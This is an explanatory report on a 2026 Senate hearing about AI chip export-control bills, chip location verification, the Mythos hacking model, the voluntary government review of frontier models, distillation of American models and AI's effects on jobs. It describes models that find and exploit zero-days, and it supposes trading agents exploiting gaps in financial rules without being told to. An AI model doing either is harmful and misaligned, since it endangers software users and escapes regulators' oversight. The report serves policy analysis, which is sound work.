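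The bill has critics on both sides. The chip industry opposes Congress's involvement in licensing, and Flynn's objection to writing technical limits into law applies most to this bill. According to Lawfare, McGuire thinks the January H200 rule cannot prevent Chinese companies from catching up and that the only sensible policy is to stop selling AI chips to China altogether. A law that permits some H200 sales would not do that.

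Banks tells the industry that the bill only writes Trump's own policy into law. This is largely true of Blackwells, which BIS already normally refuses to license for China. The practical change is that the president could not offer them to Beijing during trade talks. Supporters of the bill want exactly that, and they have reason to worry, because the administration has used the Affiliates Rule as a bargaining tool. But the bill would also prevent the president from getting anything in return for relaxing the restriction.

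The text would let American companies that the government designates as trusted send covered chips to their own data centers in most other countries without the usual licenses. The strategy would also have to include a judgment on whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is the central question in Nvidia's case for selling them.

### The Chip Security Act

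The U.S. government has few ways to know where a server's chips are once the server has left the country. The Chip Security Act, S. 1705 in the Senate and H.R. 3447 in the House, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. Cotton and Warren support it in the Senate, and Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, helped write the House bill.

The best-known method is location verification, which estimates a chip's position from how quickly it answers a message. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends back the result, and the server times the exchange. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

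Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a correct answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. It could be in a data center in Malaysia, but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore.

A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because busy networks and indirect cable routes add delay and can make a chip in Malaysia look farther away than it is. A smuggler can also add delay, but cannot make a chip in China look close to Singapore without extracting its key and installing it in a device in Singapore. Some chips will not respond at all because they are broken, switched off or in a data center cut off from the internet for security. A missing response is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling.

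The method would have helped against the scheme prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, because the dummy servers would have had no chip with the right key and could not have answered a message.

But the Act might not require this method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. That version defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and would have up to a year after the bill became law to require one that can reliably detect diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

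Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The objection does not depend on legal expertise, and the Super Micro dummies illustrate it. The Act would leave this weakness in place if the Commerce Department settled for scheduled visits. Faisal describes the December version as calling for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the department would still have this choice.

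Flynn objected to the Act for a different reason. He accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but said a government mandate would make it look as if Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. Foreign customers already fear this. Flynn pointed to a European Union proposal to assess whether the bloc relies too much on foreign cloud services, which he attributed to worries about an American "kill switch".

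Supporters can reply that knowing where a chip is does not let anyone turn it off. The provision Rehman quotes calls for a way to verify diversion, not a way to disable chips. This answers the technical concern better than the commercial one. A customer in Europe cannot easily check everything a chip's firmware does, and may buy elsewhere because of a mistaken suspicion. Flynn called allies' concerns about American technology "unfounded", so he is arguing that suspicion alone could reduce sales.

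Nvidia has since weakened this argument. According to Faisal, it announced on November 30 that many of its foreign customers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Foreign buyers now have reason to fear American tracking even if Congress does nothing. MIT Technology Review reported in November, as Newsroom America noted, that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. This makes it hard to argue that the technology isn't ready, although a system Nvidia runs for its own customers could still fail against a determined smuggler.

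### The MATCH Act and chipmaking equipment

The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act concern finished chips, while the MATCH Act concerns the machines China needs to make its own chips. Feith told the committee that access to these machines may be the most important export control issue, because they let China build a chip industry, beyond the immediate compute that finished chips provide.

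A factory makes a chip by building up layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition machines add a thin film of material. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film or change the material's electrical properties. Inspection machines check for defects along the way. The factory repeats the cycle dozens of times, and a fault in any layer can ruin the chip.

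Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers and can print much finer patterns in a single exposure. A factory without EUV can partly make up the difference by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this is slower and increases the chance of errors. That is one reason China's SMIC struggles to make chips as dense as TSMC's.

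Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and China has never been able to buy them. Flynn said companies in allied countries are still allowed to sell China other equipment, including DUV lithography machines and tools for deposition, modification and inspection, in some cases even to organizations on the Entity List. Tokyo Electron of Japan is another major supplier. Feith added that American equipment makers also export to Chinese customers from their sites abroad.

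According to Flynn, Chinese factories use the DUV machines they buy to make AI chips, and Chinese engineers use allied equipment to try to build their own EUV machine. If the engineers succeed, the most effective export control of the past decade will become much weaker.

Flynn and Feith therefore agreed that American controls on these machines are not enough alone. Flynn concluded that Washington should work out common controls with its allies, and did not endorse the MATCH Act. Feith noted that the administration had held important negotiations without results so far, and he wanted Congress to add pressure.

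Andy Kim and Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, on April 2, with support from the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican Jim Risch. According to the Office of Sen. Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the bill targets "chokepoint" equipment, which China cannot build itself. That focus makes sense because cutting off machines that China can already make would mostly move sales from foreign suppliers to Chinese ones.

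Under the version in the defense package, allies would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they refused, the United States could use its powers over foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. In effect, a Dutch or Japanese company would need American permission to sell a machine to China even if its own government allowed the sale. The United States has leverage because the supply chains overlap. ASML, for instance, makes light sources in San Diego for its lithography machines.

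The main objection is that a threat could damage the cooperation it is meant to produce. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to give up their companies' sales on an American timetable, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Equipment makers might also respond by replacing American parts, which would weaken Washington's leverage. Flynn's general warning that broad, one-sided measures can make controls less effective applies to this part of the bill.

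Supporters can answer that the patient approach has been tried for years. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019, yet seven years later China could still buy other important equipment from allies. A deadline gives allied governments a reason to settle the matter, and they can blame Washington for it when Beijing complains. Beijing already complained in July, when it denounced the move to add the three bills to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

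Negotiators have softened the bill's restrictions on servicing. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted tools in China. Under the version Faisal describes, companies such as ASML would need American permission to do so. Chip factories depend on the toolmaker's engineers and spare parts to keep complex machines accurate, so ending servicing would gradually reduce what China can do with machines it already owns.

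The size of that change would depend on how many requests BIS approved. If it refused them all, the effect would be the same as the original ban. If it approved most of them, Chinese factories could keep running their existing machines much as before, and the Act would mainly limit how many new ones they could add.

### The three smaller bills

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. Unlike the November BIS rule on rentals, the Act could also cover data centers inside the United States.

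The AI Overwatch Act now also contains language, supported by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers. If that language becomes law, the restrictions on renting chips would be in statute as well as in a rule that BIS can withdraw. Its other effects would depend on the final wording, especially on whether it covers data centers inside the United States.

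The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is about distillation. Feith described it as a framework for identifying foreign actors that copy closed American models and sharing information about the threat with the models' owners. Flynn also wanted Congress to act on distillation, but asked it to consult the industry first so that the rules would not hinder legitimate business.

The Chip EQUIP Act is in a sense the reverse of the MATCH Act. It would help keep equipment from "foreign entities of concern" out of American chip factories that receive public money. Feith called this a basic measure for supply chain integrity. It would protect American factories from unreliable or compromised machines but do little to slow China's own production.

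### Flynn's alternative: money and direction for BIS

Flynn thought Congress would be taking over work it had created BIS to do if it wrote technical limits into statute. He warned that if companies came to expect Congress to regulate particular technologies, BIS would lose authority and American businesses would face more uncertainty.

The history of the controls partly supports his view. BIS replaced its first test for AI chips after a year, once Nvidia had designed chips to avoid it. Congress would probably have taken longer to make that change.

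Yet the largest reversals of the past two years had little to do with technology. The administration blocked sales of the H20 and allowed them again three months later, though the chip had not changed. Flynn fears that Congress would create uncertainty, but in this case the executive branch created it, and a fixed threshold would have reduced it.

His objection also does not apply equally to the three main bills. The Chip Security Act, in the House committee's version, sets a goal and lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The MATCH Act sets a deadline for diplomacy. Only the AI Overwatch Act consists mainly of numbers, and they set a minimum level of restriction. BIS could still refuse licenses for weaker chips and add other restrictions, so the numbers would mainly prevent it from being more lenient. As chips improve, the numbers will cover products that are further behind the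 best ones, which is a serious drawback only for someone who wants to sell those chips to China.

The bill as introduced would let BIS change the thresholds after the 24-month lock if the change did not harm national security. BIS would need a majority vote of the committee of agencies that reviews export licenses and would have to consult Congress at least 30 days in advance.

Flynn's case for more money is stronger, and it does not conflict with the bills. Congress raised the bureau's budget by $44 million last year. He supported a further increase of $215 million, which was in both the president's budget request and the spending bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved on May 13. He also backed five House bills on how BIS handles licensing, compliance and enforcement. All five had advanced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee by June, but none had a Senate counterpart.

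BIS would need the money even more if the three bills passed. Under the original AI Overwatch text, each H200 license would require several certifications with supporting analysis and a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. BIS would also have to set standards for tracking chips and decide on requests to service machines in China. Without enough staff, it would probably fall further behind on ordinary licenses. Feith asked the committee to check whether BIS had the staff and expertise for its work.

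### From the committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three main bills, the last of them on April 22, when it approved the MATCH Act as one of 15 Republican-led bills on export controls. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances MATCH Act* calls the session the largest significant export control markup in the history of Congress. Bloomberg Law expected objections from both the White House and the industry in *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

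In the Senate, the bills went into the manager's amendment to the defense bill in July, a month after Warren's request. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill have agreed on, so inclusion suggests wide support. But on July 14, the day Banks announced this, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of the bill's cost and the war with Iran, not because of chips.

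The full Senate had apparently not passed its own version of the defense authorization bill by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the bill that the full House had passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. House and Senate leaders then negotiated a common text. In August, three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, had also written to the House's Republican leaders to demand passage of the chip bills, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*.

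By December, the measures needed only Scott's approval, because his committee has authority over export controls. Politico described his December 3 endorsement as the first time he had signaled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott had thus gone almost six months without publicly backing or rejecting the bills Warren had asked him to put to a vote.

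The drawback of avoiding a markup was that negotiators shortened the Blackwell ban and relaxed the servicing rules in private, with no Banking Committee vote to record which members wanted each change. In a markup, members would have proposed changes in public and voted on them.

Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, failed at this stage in 2025. The Senate passed it as part of its defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support.

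The bills have a better chance this time. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. As an advocate, he may be too hopeful, but his estimate appeared hours before the Huang hearing and may not reflect Scott's approval. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, since he wants more military spending and continued funding for the war. A veto is therefore less of a danger to the chip bills than a last-minute deal that weakens them or removes them from the final text.

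## Cyberattacks, government testing of models and copying by rivals

Two months before the hearing, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too capable at hacking to release to the public. The announcement led to the executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary government review of such models. The witnesses also used Mythos as their main example of the dangers of AI apart from competition with China.

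### What Mythos could do

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. To use one, an attacker must write an exploit, a program that breaks in through the flaw. Finding zero-days and writing exploits both normally take rare skills. Mythos could do both, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities".

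Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days. That suggests at least a fortyfold increase, but those 500 were all in open-source software, and the larger figure may include other software.

In its own assessment, Anthropic reported that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The company withheld most details because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. That was the responsible choice, but it meant outsiders could not check most of the findings at the time.

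Banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so they share those flaws. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. Flynn told the committee that the latest models can also fix flaws at extraordinary scale and speed, and that developers had given security companies and operators of critical infrastructure access for this purpose. But a flaw remains open until the software's maker writes a patch and each user installs it, and an attacker needs only one open flaw. A small bank that relies on an outside supplier may wait a long time for the patch and its installation.

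Feith called Mythos a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking may become, and expected similar warnings in biology. He used it to argue that the United States should not sell adversaries the technology behind such models. Export controls may delay a Chinese equivalent, but they don't stop criminals from misusing American models. The delay may be short, since the best downloadable models trailed closed ones by only six to seven months on cybersecurity in October. Holding back chips or models mainly gives defenders time to install patches.

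### The executive order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a review with AI developers. It works in three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
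2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is optional, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. It gives officials no power to stop a release if they find a danger. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

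Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports, including Huamani's, instead described them as a period before public release. The order does not give a purpose for the 30 days. Just Security, a legal website, cites press coverage suggesting that officials would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Much of the order deals with defense. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs the cybersecurity agency to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

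President Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May, which would have given the government 90 days with each model. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks called the president. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and slow American developers in the race with China.

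*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the final version is even weaker than the draft. But the shorter period would mean reviewers have fewer models to test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, reviewers would have about six models to test at once under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window.

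Flynn called the order a constructive step that met an immediate need for developers, the government and trusted partners to work together. Warren objected that companies could ignore the review whenever it became inconvenient. She wanted strict, mandatory standards.

Flynn's support for a voluntary review is unsurprising, because he represents companies that it would cover. Warren's demand had support well outside her party. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had asked the president in May to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Anthropic, which would have to comply, wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

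The largest developers were willing to take part. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare. Companies that cooperated early could also hope to influence the terms, which had not yet been set. Warren's objection applies better to a developer that is short of money or in a hurry. Such a developer has the most to lose from a month's delay and may also have done the least testing of its own.

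### How the review has worked since

The administration soon showed that it could restrict a model without the order. On June 12, the day after the hearing, it told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Commerce Department used export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Fable, which had been open to the public, became unavailable to Americans too, probably because Anthropic had no easy way to check every user's nationality. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

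On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The center argues that the review is now voluntary "in name only" because any developer that refuses a request knows what happened to Anthropic.

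The Foundation for American Innovation, an institute on the right, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its launch. Its paper *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the program as involuntary licensing.

The Center for American Progress also calls the controls on Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to require licensing. That overstates the legal conflict, because the promise covers only what that section of the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department used a separate power. But for a developer waiting to release a model, the delay matters more than which law caused it.

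The center's charge of coercion is more persuasive, though the two cases do not support it equally well. Anthropic was under a binding restriction, while OpenAI agreed to a request and received clearance in 12 days. The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it is suspicious because the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with the company since February and the administration has punished critics before.

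Both cases also came before officials had finished designing the review, so they show how the administration acts when a model worries it more than how the finished process works. Outsiders can hardly judge that process because the government has kept it secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said the framework was complete by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it.

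The next day officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three people told Axios that only companies that take part will get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, and that companies left out of the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to join. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so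 the two pieces are not independent.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers and a developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Those reasons do not explain why the government also withholds the general procedure. The Next Web points out that companies cannot challenge a decision based on thresholds they have never seen. A bank also cannot tell whether anyone has tested the model it is about to use.

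Warren described the text of the order correctly, but the largest developers have not found the government easy to ignore. This strengthens her case for fixed standards, because published rules would limit officials as well as companies. Several senators have written to the administration to ask about the framework. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review.

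### Flynn's two requests to Congress

Flynn first asked Congress to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and give it more money, but did not name an amount. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests advanced models and develops security standards. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

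CAISI's position depends on which administration is in office. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. A law could stop the next commerce secretary from closing or redirecting the center. More money would address a separate problem, since Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted in May that CAISI had the resources to review every model it might receive.

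Flynn presented this request as a way to build on the June order, but the order gave CAISI a minor role. The NSA decides which models the order covers, and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies that the agencies in charge must consult.

Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributed this to a Wall Street Journal report, which cited unnamed sources and described a White House dispute over who should review models. The pause removed one of the few public sources of government test results. A law could have required CAISI to publish, whereas extra money would not have solved the problem.

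The second request concerned the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share signs of an attack, software flaws or defensive measures with each other or the government. Without that protection, a bank that noticed an attack through a flaw in widely used software might hesitate to warn other banks for fear of lawsuits, even though the warning could help them protect themselves.

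Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it only for short periods. At the time of the hearing, it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Flynn wanted a long-term renewal. The June order makes the act more important because the order's clearinghouse depends on companies volunteering what they know about flaws. Short extensions make such sharing harder, even when Congress renews the act on time, because companies have to plan for losing its protection.

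### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about copying another company's model without permission, which Feith called a "distillation attack" and "the mass IP theft of the AI age".

Feith told the committee that Chinese developers do this on a large scale, but gave no example or figures. In February 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the total would be about 16 billion tokens. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but plenty to teach an existing model particular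 skills, such as writing code.

The accusation comes from a competitor with a commercial interest in restrictions. Its account records could show who asked the questions, but not how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Some similarity between models is also unintentional, because the internet is full of AI-written text that developers may train on.

"Theft" is also a debatable word for it. A company that distills a model does not take its code or weights, and may have paid for the answers. Using false accounts breaks the provider's terms, but it is less clear that the answers belong to the provider. American developers are in a weak position to object on principle, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

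The White House acknowledged the problem in a public memo in April 2026. Feith said it had taken no action by June, and compared this with two decades of failure to stop Chinese hackers from stealing trade secrets. He wanted Congress to pass the model theft bill in response. According to Parekh, Washington and American developers moved in November to cut off Chinese access to American models' outputs.

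Flynn argued that any solution would need better information sharing between companies and with the government. A rival copying a model can spread its questions over thousands of accounts at several developers, so that no single company sees the whole pattern. Strict limits could shut out the legitimate businesses Flynn was concerned about, because a company that uses a model to sort millions of documents also sends huge numbers of similar requests.

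### AI agents in financial markets

Rinehart warned of a danger that could arise without an attack. Banks and investment funds may soon delegate decisions to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. If large institutions build their agents on the same model, the agents may react to the same news in the same way and at the same time.

Suppose 20 banks hold the same bond, and each bank's agent has a 10% chance of misreading a news report and selling. If the agents make mistakes independently, two banks will sell on average, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. If all 20 agents share one model and make the same mistakes, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that every bank sells at once. The price would then collapse, and other agents might take the fall as a reason to sell too. A regulator that tested each bank's agent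 separately would see the same 10% error rate in both cases.

Real agents would be less alike than this, because banks would give them different data and instructions. Rinehart described such a crash as one of several possibilities that Congress should prepare for.

Speed makes the problem worse, because agents can carry out a complicated strategy before a person has understood the first step. Older trading programs were fast too, but they followed narrow rules set by their designers. Rinehart warned that agents can fail in ways nobody foresaw, which makes them harder to test beforehand and their failures harder to explain. Agents could also find gaps in financial rules faster than regulators can close them, even if nobody at the bank told the agents to break a rule.

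To judge how alike the agents are, regulators would need to know which models each institution relies on. The data collection bill from Warren and Blumenthal could help if it covered this. Regulators would need the same information if a model suddenly became unavailable. When Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks in June, any bank that depended on it would have had to find a replacement at the same time as every other user.

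## Jobs, productivity and small businesses

By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI speeds up many tasks, but little evidence that it had changed average pay or employment. The main exception may be people starting white-collar careers, who have had more trouble finding work since 2022. Economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

### What senators and witnesses expected

Scott said AI should strengthen American workers and not make them "feel replaceable", according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript. Warren acknowledged that nobody knows how AI will affect employment in the long term, but wanted to start taxing AI now to pay for education and new jobs. Alsobrooks said AI has to expand opportunity for workers learning new tools and small businesses trying to compete.

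Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, another Democrat on the committee, has focused on measurement. At another Senate committee's July hearing, she asked how the government should collect data on AI's effects and protect workers in vulnerable jobs, as her office reported in *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions Experts on How to Protect American Workers* (2026).

Flynn told the senators that AI is shifting and creating jobs rather than replacing them. He cited 1.3 million new jobs attributed to AI in LinkedIn data, and a trade group's estimate that data centers support 5.5 million jobs in the United States. The first figure leaves out jobs lost. Estimates of the jobs an industry "supports" usually include jobs at its suppliers and at the shops where its workers spend their pay, so they are much larger than the number of people the industry employs.

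Myers West argued that the industry's idea of success depends on displacing workers and making their jobs less valuable. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also feared a "jobs apocalypse". Altman said in late May that this now looked less likely, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). AI may also pay for itself without displacing workers, if a company uses it to get more work out of the staff it has.

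### Gains on particular tasks

The first major study of AI in a real company supports the hopeful view. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,179 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, while novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more.

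The published version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), covers 5,172 agents and shows an average productivity gain of 15%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Rinehart summarized about a dozen other studies, most of which also found that AI made people faster and helped the weakest performers most. The results were worse when the task was too hard for the AI. In one experiment, business workers using AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it when the AI could handle the work. On a task the researchers had chosen to be too hard for the AI, workers using it were 19% less likely to reach the right answer.

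Newer research on customer service is also mixed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, divided agents into five groups. Using an AI assistant cut response times by about 12% in one group and raised them by about 9% in another, whose customers also came back more often.

### Pay, hours and company productivity

Denmark has some of the best evidence on pay, because its tax authorities record every employee's earnings and hours each month. Rinehart relied on Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which links those records to surveys of chatbot use. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful.

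Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed after the launch of ChatGPT for chatbot users and for similar people who did not use chatbots. They found no effect on earnings or hours. The 2025 version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The March 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out average effects larger than 2%. The finding of no effect held even for daily users.

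Rinehart attributed this to small time savings and employers' failure to pass them on in wages. Workers saved 2.8% of their time on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. If their pay had risen by the full 2.8%, the study would have detected it. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. That could benefit the employer but would not show up in pay records.

Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who moved to a new occupation than for other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard think such moves could eventually raise average pay, although people who change occupations may be more ambitious to begin with.

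Rinehart also described a 2026 working paper from the European Investment Bank on more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States. Productive companies may adopt AI sooner, which would make its effect on productivity look larger than it is. To get around this, the researchers predicted each European company's use of AI from that of comparable American companies, whose AI use the European company does not control. They found that AI raised labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment, and that wages rose at companies using it.

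The method is imperfect because an industry that adopts AI early in America may be growing on both continents for some other reason. A 4% gain is still plausible, but well short of a productivity boom.

Large gains on tasks become small gains for companies partly because people work with others. A worker can answer email faster alone, but shortening a meeting depends on colleagues too. Rinehart cited an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 companies, in which AI users spent 31% less time on email but no less time in meetings.

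Rinehart expects larger gains once companies reorganize, as they did with electricity. American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s but completed the change only in the 1940s. The largest gains came after factories stopped arranging machines around a central engine and redesigned their buildings. AI could spread faster because offices can change their software without rebuilding.

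Rinehart was less convincing on inequality. He said the available evidence "simply doesn't support" the worry that AI will increase it, but most of that evidence covers only the first two or three years of chatbots. He also argued that workers can gain even if their share of national income falls. If that share falls from 60% to 50%, for example, total pay still rises as long as the economy grows by more than 20%. This is correct, but the larger total could be divided very unevenly among workers.

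### Young workers

Rinehart described *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, as arguably the strongest study of AI and early careers. According to his summary, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. Entry-level jobs declined where people use AI to automate work but not where they mostly use it as an aid.

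The decline remained after the researchers allowed for anything that affected a whole company at once, such as higher interest rates, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation. The decline could still be due to causes that affect one occupation more than others, such as tech companies having hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

In May 2026, by contrast, Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale found "no strong evidence of impacts as of yet" in the data behind the official monthly employment reports. Earlier work by the lab had not found the unusual increase in people changing occupations that would be expected if AI were pushing many workers out of their jobs.

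Rinehart, citing the economist Jed Kolko, attributed the disagreement mainly to how researchers measure exposure to AI. Researchers usually cannot see what AI has done to a particular job, so they score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or by how people use AI in it. Different scores put different occupations in the "exposed" group. Those occupations may also differ in how much employers hired for them during the pandemic, how well they suit remote work and how much tariffs affect them. If a score classes many programmers as exposed, the results will therefore also reflect the end of the boom in hiring programmers.

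The results also depend on which workers and data a study uses. If people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, and their employment falls by 6% while everyone else's rises by 7.5%, total employment still rises by about 6%, so the occupation's average would not show the young workers' losses. *Canaries* uses company payroll records, whereas the official survey covers only about 60,000 households and so includes few young workers in any one occupation. A graduate who never gets a first job is also not counted as changing occupations. Nunn's result is therefore a reason to doubt that AI has caused widespread job losses, but it is weaker evidence about young people.

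Humlum and Vestergaard test the explanation more directly in their revised Danish study. They found the same decline in early-career jobs in Denmark, but workplaces that promoted chatbots had cut back no more than others. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the simple explanation that employers adopted AI and then stopped hiring beginners. Some employers may have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, and about 40% of workers had used chatbots where the employer did nothing to encourage them.

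Rinehart offers another explanation, which is that ChatGPT lets people apply for many more jobs and lets employers advertise openings they are not serious about filling. Employers then struggle to tell who really wants the job, and beginners have no portfolio or references to help them stand out. This explanation fits the Danish result, because all employers receive the extra applications whether or not they use AI themselves. It explains less well why the American decline was concentrated in work that AI can automate.

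### Layoffs attributed to AI

Myers West told the committee that companies had attributed 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, about 5% of that year's job losses. The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts the layoffs companies announce. The 5% is therefore a share of announced layoffs rather than of all American layoffs, which exceed 1.5 million in a typical month. The number attributed to AI has since grown, with the firm counting 21,490 planned layoffs due to AI and automation in April 2026 alone, according to Legis1, which covers Congress.

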